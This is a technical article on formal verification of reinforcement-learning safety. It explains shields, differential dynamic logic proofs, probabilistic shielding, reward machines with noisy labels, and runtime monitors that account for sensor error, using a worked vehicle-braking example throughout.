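# Formal verification of reinforcement learning safety when the symbolic state must be estimated from sensors

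## Background: how a safety proof constrains a learning agent

Formal verification of reinforcement learning uses mathematical proof to show that an agent that learns by trial and error will follow a stated safety rule. The rule concerns named quantities, such as positions, speeds or fuel level, which together make up the symbolic state. Most such proofs assume a state oracle, a source that supplies the exact and complete symbolic state at every step. A robot or car outside a simulator has only its sensors, so it must estimate those quantities and will sometimes get them wrong.

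### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to collect more reward. This process is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S with a starting state, a set of actions A, a reward function R and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

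Nothing in that objective keeps the agent out of danger while it learns what actions do by trying them. Safe exploration requires the agent to follow the safety rule during training as well as afterward. A designer can penalize unsafe actions, but the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, Communications of the ACM, 2025) points out that this does not guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring and takes only the actions it rates best. Another approach, the constrained MDP, limits the expected total of a separate cost. As *RECREG* (2026) notes, that limit holds only on average, so single runs can still go badly wrong.

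### What a proof adds to testing

Testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) calls testing alone intractable for self-driving cars on open roads. Formal verification starts from a dynamics model, a mathematical description of how the symbolic state changes after an action, and proves that every run the model allows stays safe, including infinitely many that nobody will ever simulate. The theorem is about the model, so a machine with a valid proof can still crash if the model omits something that matters for safety.

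For vehicles and other physical machines, much of this work uses differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems in which a computer acts at intervals while physics runs continuously in between. Its programs can assign values, choose freely between options, test a condition and follow a differential equation. If α is such a program, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. The typical safety theorem has this form:

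`Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

Ctrl is one decision by the controller, Plant is the physics until the next decision, and the star stands for any number of repetitions. If the initial state satisfies Init, then the state satisfies Safe after any number of these rounds.

The number of rounds is unlimited, so the proof goes by induction. The person doing the proof supplies an inductive invariant, a condition J on the state. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, then splits the theorem into three smaller claims, which *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) sets out: Init implies J; one round that starts in J ends in J; and J implies Safe. Finding J is usually the hard part, because Safe itself rarely works. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed satisfies Safe because it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in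 time, so J has to exclude such states.

### A braking rule, with the exact state known

Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v toward an obstacle at distance g. Control steps are at most T seconds apart, and at each one the controller either accelerates at rate a or brakes at rate B. The vehicle is safe if g > 0. The problem is to determine when the controller may accelerate.

A vehicle that brakes from speed v at rate B needs a distance v²/(2B) to stop. That suggests the invariant J: g > v²/(2B), or in words, the vehicle can still stop in time. Now suppose it accelerates for the full T seconds. It covers vT + aT²/2 and ends at speed v + aT, from which it needs another (v + aT)²/(2B) to stop. Both distances have to fit into the gap:

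g > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)

With v = 10 m/s, a = 2 m/s², T = 0.5 s and B = 4 m/s², the terms are 5 m, 0.25 m and 121/8 = 15.125 m, so the gap must exceed 20.375 m. The stopping distance from 10 m/s is only 12.5 m, so a vehicle with a 15 m gap is safe but must brake now to stay safe.

The induction step shows that both accelerating and braking preserve J. If the controller accelerates, the inequality is J evaluated after T seconds. A step that ends early covers less ground and ends at a lower speed, so J holds then too. If the controller brakes for a time t, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by vt − Bt²/2, so their difference stays the same and J still holds. J implies g > 0 because a stopping distance is never negative.

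Two rounds show the rule at work. From a 25 m gap the controller may accelerate, since 25 > 20.375. Half a second later the gap is 19.75 m and the speed 11 m/s, and another burst of acceleration would need 23.75 m. Now it must brake, and it will stop with 4.625 m to spare. (All of this reads g and v as the true gap and speed; a sensor that can be wrong calls for a wider margin.)

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the same rule for a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. Their contribution is to start with cautious bounds on quantities such as the real braking rate and tighten them as measurements come in.

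Safety proofs for full-size software have to be indirect. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the component of an open-source driving system that steers the car along a planned path. Ishii proved safety for a simplified model and then checked, on recorded simulator runs, whether the real software stayed within the model's assumptions. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

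### Shields

A shield checks each action the agent proposes against a safety model and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. In the braking example, the shield evaluates one inequality and replaces "accelerate" with "brake" when the inequality fails. Because the proof covers the shield, the learned policy can be any neural network and needs no proof of its own.

Fulton and Platzer built such a scheme on dL. They derive two runtime checks from the safety proof. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller could have chosen the proposed action, and the model monitor tests whether the last observed change of state fits the differential equations. They prove that if the model describes the environment accurately, every state the agent reaches while learning is safe. In their definitions, they assume that "the agent can directly observe the entire state".

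The experimenters tested the shielded method on a simulated car that follows another, running each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary Q-learning (a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state) crashed from 10,492 of them, while the shielded version crashed from none. A safety proof does not guarantee that the agent does its job well. The shielded version braked so much that it lost the car ahead from 12,375 starting states, and it followed properly from only 473, compared with 72 for the unshielded learner. When the experimenters added random jumps in position that the model did not contain, the theorem no longer applied, and policies from the shielded method crashed from only 3, 7 and 5 starting states after three lengths of training.

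Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked with finite models instead, and treated safety as a game between the agent and a hostile environment. To solve the game, their method starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into that set whatever the agent does, until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, which is an inductive invariant because from each of them some action is certain to lead back into the region. The shield permits exactly those actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it has the properties of correctness (no violation occurs as long as the model is right) and minimum interference (the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation).

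One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at full inflow add 6 litres, so a tank that starts at 94 litres could be full before the valve is allowed to close. The 93-litre limit was computed by solving a game with 602 states and does not appear in the specification.

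In current usage, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and a post-shield overrides an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield needs a fallback action, such as braking or landing, in case the system leaves the winning region.

### "Never" and "with probability at least p"

For the braking rule and the water tank, the proof guarantees that no run the model allows ever reaches an unsafe state. This kind of guarantee must hold in a rare, extreme gust as well as in an everyday breeze, so for a drone in wind there may be no policy that meets it. The alternative is to guarantee that, with probability at least p, no violation occurs over H steps. The limit H matters because an event with a small fixed chance at every step will eventually happen.

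Shields for the second kind work with the risk of an action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the probability of a violation within H steps if the agent takes action a now and the safest available actions from then on:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and m(s′) is the smallest achievable probability of a violation in the remaining H − 1 steps. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most the threshold δ. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues with H = 20, a drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it aside. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With δ = 0, the drone took a long way round and earned less reward. It learned faster with δ = 0.03 or 0.05 than with δ = 0 or no shield.

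The shield applies δ to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed δ. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and a safe one never fails. With δ = 0.1, the shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could still choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34.

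Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this happens in practice. On a power-management benchmark with an intended limit of 0.01, a shield that compares each action's risk with the safest action's risk let a reward-seeking agent fail with probability 0.479, the same as with no shield. They also prove that no shield can always block every policy that exceeds the limit while allowing every policy within it. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is not. The shield has access only to the room the agent entered, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let an unacceptable one through. This conflict does not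 arise when the guarantee is that failure never happens. The shields that Heck and colleagues propose keep to the limit but sometimes block actions unnecessarily.

When engineers estimate the transition function from data, the safety guarantee itself holds only with some probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a set of plausible transition probabilities from samples and builds a shield that works for the worst member of the set. The guarantee has a data confidence c, which is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that it is valid. With c = 0.99 and p = 0.95, there is up to a 1% chance of drawing a data set that yields a shield for which the 95% figure may be false, and engineers cannot tell from the data whether they have drawn one.

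### When the state is hidden

The standard model for an agent that cannot observe the state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent can then keep a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible true states given its past actions and observations. After each step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

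b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

Here the sum runs over the previous states s, and N scales the new probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the probability that an obstacle is near a parked vehicle is 0.2, and the vehicle's sensor is right 90% of the time whether or not one is there. A reading of "far" lowers the probability to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027. An obstacle could still be near, so a "never" guarantee has to account for that possibility.

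Planning with beliefs is far harder than planning with states, and some versions of the problem are undecidable. Könighofer and colleagues report that cautious shields for POMDPs nevertheless exist for non-trivial examples. Where the state is fully known, shielding methods can handle models with billions of states, though they were first applied to computer games and only recently to robotics and driving. According to the survey, a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

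Current tools leave it to the user to translate the agent's observations into states of the safety model. The library that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 requires the user to supply a function for this, which in the simplest case just copies the agent's coordinates. Alshiekh and colleagues had also needed such states in their experiment with Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from screen images alone, and with the shield in place it never broke the rules. The shield, however, took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state rather than from the images.

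## What the state oracle supplies, and how a proof fails without it

In the braking example, the shield needs the gap g and the speed v, and the proof assumes that both are correct at the moment of the decision. A simulator can supply them because it stores them as variables. On a real vehicle, a perception map ψ, usually a neural network, turns a sensor reading z into an estimated state ŝ = ψ(z). The true state s consists of the actual gap and speed.

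Let φ(s, a) be the shield's test, which for acceleration is the inequality on the gap. The induction step of the proof shows that if the invariant J holds in state s and φ(s, a) is true, J still holds after action a. At runtime, the shield evaluates φ(ŝ, a), where ŝ is the estimate of s. The proof carries over only if φ(ŝ, a) implies φ(s, a). With a state oracle, this implication is trivial because ŝ and s are the same. Without one, the implication is a missing premise, and a theorem prover will not flag it because the theorem it checked does not include sensors.

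### The parts of the assumption

A state oracle must report every object that matters for safety, give exact values, include quantities that no sensor measures directly, and be up to date. Each of these requirements can fail while the others hold.

The simplest failure comes from measurement error. At 10 m/s the vehicle may accelerate only if the gap exceeds 20.375 m. Suppose the estimated gap is 21 m and the true gap is 19.5 m. The shield allows the vehicle to accelerate, and half a second later the true gap is 14.25 m and the speed is 11 m/s. Stopping now takes 15.125 m, so even under full braking the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s. Given the true gap, the shield would have made the vehicle brake at once, and it would have stopped with 7 m to spare. The physics matched the model throughout, and the true starting state satisfied J. The only premise that failed was that "accelerate"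 passes the test in the true state.

An error in the other direction reduces performance because the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. If the estimate lies outside J while the true state is still inside it, the error can also produce a stuck state, in which the shield allows no action.

Missing an object is a different failure from mismeasuring one, because there is no wrong number to correct. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car at position x that must not pass a stop sign at position m. The verified rule permits acceleration only if the distance m − x is large enough for the car's speed. But a real car isn't given m and has to detect the sign and estimate its position from camera images. If the detector misses the sign and the software treats a missing sign as infinitely far away, the rule always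 permits acceleration, and the proof offers no protection because it covers only detected objects.

Even a perfect detector cannot determine a quantity that its input does not reveal. Suppose a camera takes a still image from 21 m away. At 10 m/s the vehicle may accelerate, but at 12 m/s it would need a gap of 27.375 m, so it must brake. The image is the same in both cases, so ψ, being a function, returns the same estimate. A sharper lens would not change this, but a second image would let the software work out the speed. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) accounts for this need for history in its definitions. A perfect-perception shield assigns a set of allowed actions to each true state, whereas an imperfect-perception shield assigns one to each history of actions and observations. Some quantities stay hidden even with a history of images, such as the fuel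 level when the only sensor is a forward-facing camera.

The last part of the assumption is that the values are current. Suppose a laser measures the gap as exactly 21 m, but the reading reaches the shield 0.1 s late, while the vehicle travels at a steady 10 m/s. The true gap is now 20 m, but the shield allows acceleration, and the vehicle again cannot stop in time. Here, any delay above about 0.06 s leads to this failure. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces such delays to data collection, processing and transmission, and warns that ignoring them can cause safety-critical failures. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) builds shields that remain safe when input arrives late by adding the worst-case delay to the safety game between agent and environment. The shield then has to choose its action without knowing exactly which state the system has reached since the last reading.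 The researchers tested these shields in the driving simulator CARLA, on collisions with pedestrians and between cars at intersections. *Towards Responsible AI* defines the controllability of a state as the longest delay at which that state still counts as safe.

### A theorem about the estimate

A proof can also include the perception map and still not show that the true state is safe. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) shields an agent that learns from images, using a trained object detector as ψ. Its safety theorem concludes that safe(ŝ) holds at every step, meaning that the estimated state is always safe. In the braking example, this would mean that the estimated gap never reaches zero. That conclusion would still hold if the vehicle had crashed, with a true gap of zero, while the estimated gap was 1 m.

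Extending the guarantee from the estimated state to the true state takes one more step. Hunt and colleagues assume that every estimated position is within a distance ε of the true one. In a worked example, they require the estimated distance to the obstacle to exceed the possible error, which ensures that the true distance is positive. The general theorem does not include this step, so anyone applying it has to include the margin in the definition of "safe".

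The theorem also has a premise that is harder to grant, that the estimated states obey the dynamics model, so that each estimate is a state the model could have reached from the previous one. Bounded error does not ensure this. In the run where the true gap shrinks from 25 m to 19.75 m in half a second, errors of up to 1 m could produce estimates of 24 m and 20.75 m. The gap then appears to shrink by 3.25 m, but a vehicle that accelerates from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² covers 5.25 m in that time, so no run of the model contains such a step. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable" for most practical systems, but for this one that seems right only if the model is loose enough to allow for jitter in the estimates. They also make the strong assumption that the detector locates every object and that the designer knows an upper limit on how many there are. If the limit is five and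 the detector finds only three of four objects, the designer cannot tell from the limit that one is missing.

### Can good sensors stand in for the oracle?

Hunt and colleagues object that earlier shields checked the rule on a symbolic state that their designers assumed to be free of noise, such as the simulator variables in the Seaquest experiment. A physical robot has to infer the state through a perception system that is imperfect and "perhaps even untrusted". In safety-critical settings the guarantee has to hold always, even in very rare events, so an inference that is usually right is not enough. The earlier guarantees therefore do not transfer to a real robot as they stand.

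Only the last premise leaves much room for dispute. Someone who accepts a small probability of failure could skip the proof and test the whole system, including perception. Fulton and colleagues object that this would take a lot of driving and that the testing would have to start again after even a slight modification.

The argument that modern sensors are good enough to make the error negligible has some force for measurement error. If the true gap falls short of the required gap by d, the vehicle in the example hits the obstacle at √(2Bd). A shortfall of 1 cm means an impact at 0.28 m/s, and an extra centimetre of margin would prevent it. The agent that Hunt and colleagues shielded with their detector took no unsafe actions in any of four simple simulated environments.

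But the reply needs an error bound that holds for every reading. A small average error is not enough, because an agent rewarded for speed accelerates whenever the shield allows it. The agent therefore spends much of its time close to the boundary, where small errors change whether the shield allows an action. The reply also doesn't address the other parts of the assumption, because more precise distances do not correct for missed objects or late readings.

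High accuracy can also mislead when the thing to be detected is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through the case of a robot on a grid of 108 cells, two of which hold a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot really is at a machine is

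(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the detections are false because the robot checks far more empty cells than occupied ones. False detections are dangerous when a detection permits an action, such as driving through a door once the sensor reports that it is open.

### The same assumption in reward machines

Research on task specification also relies on a form of the oracle. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress on a task. It has states such as "no coffee yet" and "carrying coffee", moves between them when named events occur, and gives a reward on certain moves. This suits tasks in which the reward depends on what happened earlier, and it can also express safety rules, such as a penalty for having run a red light. The machine gets its events from a labelling function, which returns exactly the events that happened in each step of the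 environment. This function takes a few lines of code in a simulator, but on a robot, which has to estimate events from its sensors, it would be an oracle.

In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the agent's labelling function with a fallible estimator. They compared three ways to track the reward machine's state u, each of which passes its result to the learned policy.

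The Naive method treats the estimator's best guess as fact. At every step, it updates the machine's state u to next(u, ℓ), the state that the machine enters from u on label ℓ, so one wrong label carries over into all later steps. In a toy problem, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. One nearby cell holds worthless pyrite, but the robot gives it a 0.6 probability of being gold. The Naive agent typically digs there, counts the gold as found and heads for the depot without any gold.

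Another environment shows how this can make a safety rule fail. The agent drives down a road with a traffic light to fetch a package. Its only camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. Red is the less likely colour, so the estimator's best guess is that no violation has occurred. The Naive agent often learned to cross in reverse, including on red, because that was quicker. The rule was correct, but the estimator could not tell whether the reversing agent had broken it.

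The second method, Independent Belief Updating (IBU), keeps a belief b over the machine's states and weighs every possible label by its estimated probability p(ℓ):

b′(u) = Σ b(u′) · p(ℓ), summed over all pairs (u′, ℓ) with next(u′, ℓ) = u

This was enough for the traffic light, where the agent learned to face the light and wait for green. But the formula treats every observation as independent evidence. Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it believes has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. After one dig, the formula gives a 0.3 probability that the robot has gold, which is correct. The result rises to 0.51 after two digs and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, or about 0.97 after ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold. In the experiments, the robot did dig repeatedly in the same place.

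The error was worse in a simulated kitchen. Each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent could find out only by going in. Under IBU, the agent's belief that a given chore was done was 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, which passed 98% after ten steps. The agent wandered outside the kitchen and never cleaned it. The Naive agent solved the task because it rounded the one-in-three chance down to "not done" and went in.

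IBU also cannot correct an earlier error. Li and colleagues prove this with a machine that moves to a final state if some event occurs. After an uninformative observation, the belief that the machine is in the final state is 0.5. The next observation shows that the event never happened, so the belief should fall to zero, but IBU keeps it at 0.5 or higher because no transition leads out of the final state.

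Their remedy, Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM), trains a neural network to output the belief over machine states directly from the whole history, so it can learn which observations depend on one another. For each environment except the toy problem, they trained the network on 2,000 episodes with correct labels. Averaged over eight runs, an agent using TDM learned almost as fast as one with the true labelling function and earned almost as much final reward in all four environments. A recurrent agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress. TDM was also the most accurate of the three at predicting the machine's true state.

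TDM still needs the oracle during training, for both the labels and the rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few examples of rare events to train an accurate network, which is a serious limit for safety, where rare events matter most. The network's belief also has no error bound, so it cannot serve as a premise in a proof.

They also show that an oracle can supply information that no method could recover from the sensors. Suppose the world is in one of two states with equal probability and stays there, each state has one action that earns a reward of 1, and every observation looks the same. An agent that receives the true labels can work out the state after one step and collect the reward on every later step. Without the labels, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time on average.

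Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, first turns each sensor output into a probability, as in the coffee example. It then draws ten possible sequences of events from each recorded episode, and a logic-based learner looks for a small machine that explains most of them. Rare sequences carry little weight, so the learner can ignore them as probable sensor errors. When the machine's predictions about how episodes end become too inaccurate, the method learns a new machine.

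In the main experiments, one or two sensors were noisy, at confidence levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Prob-IRM performed about as well as a handcrafted machine on nearly all tasks, though it took longer to reach that performance. The exception was a task of visiting four places in order at confidence 0.8, where one difficult set of maps lowered the results. An older learner that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noise, and on the four-place task it failed to converge.

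At 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, slightly worse at four and much worse at five, because the chance of recording an episode without any sensor error shrinks exponentially with length. When trained classifiers replaced the artificial sensors, both Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine performed suboptimally.

Prob-IRM updates its belief in the same way as IBU and has the same flaw. If the robot stays in one cell and the coffee sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, even though the repeated readings add no new information. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in their experiments, but the kitchen example shows that it can matter. The method also still relies on part of the oracle, since it assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, perhaps because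 a human supervisor reports it.

Correlated errors also matter for shields. A detector that misses a pedestrian because of glare will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next ten frames. Multiplying ten small error rates together would greatly underestimate the chance of missing that person in all ten.

### Unknown state and unknown dynamics

Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind existing proofs: the state is known, the designer knows which actions each agent in the world might take, and the designer has a model accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. The last two concern the dynamics, and a shield that copes with unknown dynamics is easy to confuse with one that copes with an unknown state.

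In the braking example, suppose the vehicle's true braking rate is 3.5 m/s², not the 4 m/s² in the model. The required gap is then about 22.5 m, so a vehicle with an exactly measured gap of 21 m passes the old test and crashes. Here the inequality was wrong, whereas in the case of the misjudged gap the measurement was wrong. These two kinds of error also affect different parts of the formula for the risk of an action, Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′). Unknown dynamics make the probabilities P uncertain, while an unknown state makes it uncertain which s to put into the formula.

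The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handles the dynamics with an interval for each transition probability. If a transition never occurred in n samples, the upper end of its interval is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n), where τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. For τ = 0.05, this gives 0.31 after 10 samples and about 0.0002 after 20,000. The upper end never reaches zero, so sampling alone cannot rule out a transition.

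In experiments with a data confidence of 0.95 and 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair, every such shield that the researchers could build met the required safety probability. On one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Shields built from simple averages of the same kind of data often missed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

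But this shield receives the exact state, or an exact simplified version of it, at every step. More samples narrow the intervals but do not identify the agent's current state. The method also needs exact states earlier, when it counts how often each action in each state led to each outcome. If a perception system assigns some of those samples to the wrong state, the intervals can narrow around the wrong probabilities, however many samples there are.

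A runtime check may not be able to distinguish a wrong model from a wrong state estimate. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, for example, would raise the same alarm for both. If the gap appears to shrink by 3.25 m when the model predicts 5.25 m, the obstacle may be moving away, which would call for a new model, or the distance estimated from the camera may be wrong.

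## Bounded sensor error inside the proof and the runtime check

The oldest remedy for the missing oracle is to write the sensor into the model. The gap then becomes two variables, the true gap g, which the physics changes, and the measured gap ĝ, which the controller reads. Each round of the model starts with a measurement:

`Measure ≡ ĝ := *; ?(|ĝ − g| ≤ ε)`

The first instruction gives ĝ an arbitrary value, and the second discards every run in which that value is more than ε away from g. The safety theorem becomes

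`Init → [(Measure; Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

and since it covers every run, it covers every possible sequence of errors up to ε. It needs no assumption about which errors are likely.

In the braking example, let ε be 1 m. At 10 m/s the vehicle may accelerate only if the true gap exceeds 20.375 m. A reading ĝ guarantees a true gap of at least ĝ − 1, so the measured gap must exceed 21.375 m. Suppose the speedometer can also read up to 1 m/s too low. At a reading of 10 m/s, the true speed could then be 11 m/s. From that speed the vehicle covers 5.75 m while it accelerates and another 18 m while it stops. With the extra metre for the gap error, the measured gap must exceed 24.75 m.

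This supplies the premise, missing without the oracle, that an action passing the test on the estimate also passes it in the true state. The proof is short because a larger gap or a lower speed only makes acceleration safer, so checking the smallest gap and the highest speed that fit the readings is enough.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems of this kind for robots that drive along arcs among moving obstacles. The robots never collide while moving, although an obstacle may still run into a robot that has stopped. Position error and speed error are treated in separate models, each with its own machine-checked proof. The speed model still uses the true speed in one place, the test for whether the robot has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to detect that it is standing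 still even if its speed sensor is inexact.

### Why the invariant and the test use different variables

The invariant J, that the gap exceeds the stopping distance, must refer to the true gap. Suppose the true gap is 13 m and the true speed is 10 m/s. The stopping distance is 12.5 m, so the vehicle can still stop in time. The measured gap ĝ can be anything from 12 to 14 m, so a condition on ĝ could hold at one reading and fail at the next even though the vehicle is braking correctly. Such a condition also would not imply that the true state is safe, just as the theorem of Hunt and colleagues about the estimated state does not.

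Braking must not depend on a sensor reading. With the same numbers, if the sensor reports 12 m, the vehicle fails even the test for being able to stop. A controller that had to pass this test before braking would get stuck, and the vehicle would roll on into the obstacle. Braking preserves J whatever the sensor reports, so Mitsch and colleagues put no test on the braking option, and their runtime check doesn't require a new obstacle measurement when the robot brakes.

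A theorem prover might not catch this mistake. In dL, a failed test ends the run, and [α]φ is true if α has no runs. A model whose controller permits no action is therefore trivially safe, because time in the model stops.

### Turning the proof into a runtime check

Even when the model includes sensor error, the theorem assumes that the brakes work, that the obstacle behaves as modelled and that the installed software follows the verified rule. ModelPlex, the method behind Fulton and Platzer's two monitors, derives runtime checks for these assumptions from the proved model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended ModelPlex to inexact sensors and actuators.

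The derivation uses a second kind of dL formula, ⟨α⟩φ, which means that φ holds after at least one run of α. If α is one round of the model, the monitor has to check that some run of α leads from the previous values to the current ones. That formula contains free choices and differential equations, so a computer on board cannot evaluate it quickly. KeYmaera X therefore reduces it to plain arithmetic in advance, and each reduction step is a proof step. For the controller in the braking example, the result is

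acceleration = −B, or (acceleration = a and ĝ − ε > the required gap)

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) derives a ModelPlex formula of this type in its running example. The formula determines which accelerations a controller may choose at the current relative position and speed.

Checking the physics is harder, because the monitor has only readings and the model describes true values. Mitsch and Platzer's condition is that some true gap within ε of the old reading could have led, under the model, to a true gap within ε of the new one. If the speed is known exactly and the model predicts that the vehicle covers a distance d, this reduces to

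|ĝ⁺ − (ĝ − d)| ≤ 2ε

where ĝ⁺ is the new reading. In the earlier run with estimates of 24 m and 20.75 m, a monitor that trusts the readings would raise an alarm. With ε = 1 m, the new monitor accepts the step, because true gaps of 25 m and 19.75 m explain both readings.

The same "there exists" handles some quantities that no sensor measures. Suppose the controller commands 4 m/s² of braking, but the road surface may reduce it to as little as 3.2 m/s², and no sensor measures the actual rate. After half a second of braking from 10 m/s, the speed should be between 8 and 8.4 m/s, so a speed of 8.3 m/s passes and 8.6 m/s triggers an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this check preserves J, provided that J does not mention the unmeasured quantity. If the safety rule concerns a fuel level that nothing measures, some fuel level will always fit, so the check is worthless.

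### One explanation is not enough

When the monitor raises no alarm, at least one possible true state fits the readings, but the vehicle may be in a different one. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require the designer to prove in advance that J holds for every possible true value within ε of the reading, and that it still does after each round. They call a controller with this property contraction-safe. If the controller is contraction-safe, the sensor error never exceeds ε, and the monitor raises no alarm, then J holds in the true state. Their paper does not cover how to design such controllers.

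The braking rule can hold at one reading and fail at the next, even if the vehicle brakes in between. Suppose the true gap is 13.5 m at 10 m/s and the sensor reads 14 m. The possible gaps run from 13 to 15 m, all above the stopping distance of 12.5 m. The vehicle brakes for half a second, which leaves a true gap of 9 m, a speed of 8 m/s and a stopping distance of 8 m. If the sensor then reads 8.5 m, the possible gaps run from 7.5 to 9.5 m, and some of them are shorter than the stopping distance. The vehicle is no less safe than before, since the true gap still exceeds the stopping distance by 1 m, but the proof can't use that because it starts afresh from each reading.

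Combining the previous reading with the new one solves the problem. A gap of 13 to 15 m before braking becomes 8.5 to 10.5 m afterwards. Only gaps from 8.5 to 9.5 m fit both this prediction and the new reading, and all of them exceed 8 m. Mitsch and Platzer call this a rolling state estimator. It stores a lower and an upper limit on the error instead of the whole history. They prove that a monitor using it also preserves J if the controller keeps J true for every value within the current limits.

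Using past readings also helps a monitor detect slow drift. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings allows the true value to move up to 2ε(n + 1) away from the model's prediction over n steps, which is 22 m after ten steps if ε = 1 m. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another with an error of up to 0.1. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Consecutive readings differ by less than 0.2, so the simple monitor accepts them all. But the first two together put the speed between 0.55 and 0.60, and the third puts it at 0.70 or higher, so the rolling estimator raises an alarm.

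### What a fallback action can recover

When a check fails, the system switches to a fallback action. Mitsch and Platzer require that every action the fallback can take would pass the controller monitor, as full braking does in the braking example. They prove two theorems about what happens after the switch, one much stronger than the other.

In one case, the usual one for a learned policy behind a shield, the monitor rejects a proposed action before it reaches the motors. If J held beforehand and the fallback replaces the action, J still holds after the next interval, and recovery is complete, as long as the physics follows the model.

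The other theorem covers a failure of the model, which can be detected only through its physical effects. It establishes that J would still have held if the fallback had started at the last sample that passed. The alarm comes after that sample, and although braking is then the right response, no theorem guarantees that it is enough. Suppose the vehicle accelerates from a 25 m gap, and the obstacle, which the model treats as stationary, slides 5 m toward it within the half second. The gap is now 14.75 m and the stopping distance is 15.125 m. The monitor detects the deviation at the first opportunity and the vehicle brakes at full strength, but it still hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s.

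### How well the monitors worked

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for five models: aircraft avoidance, a water tank, train control, road traffic and the ground robot. With sensor error included, the derivation took about 4 seconds for the water tank and about half an hour for the robot. The robot's formula grew from 513 operators to 10,980 when the software removed the existential quantifiers.

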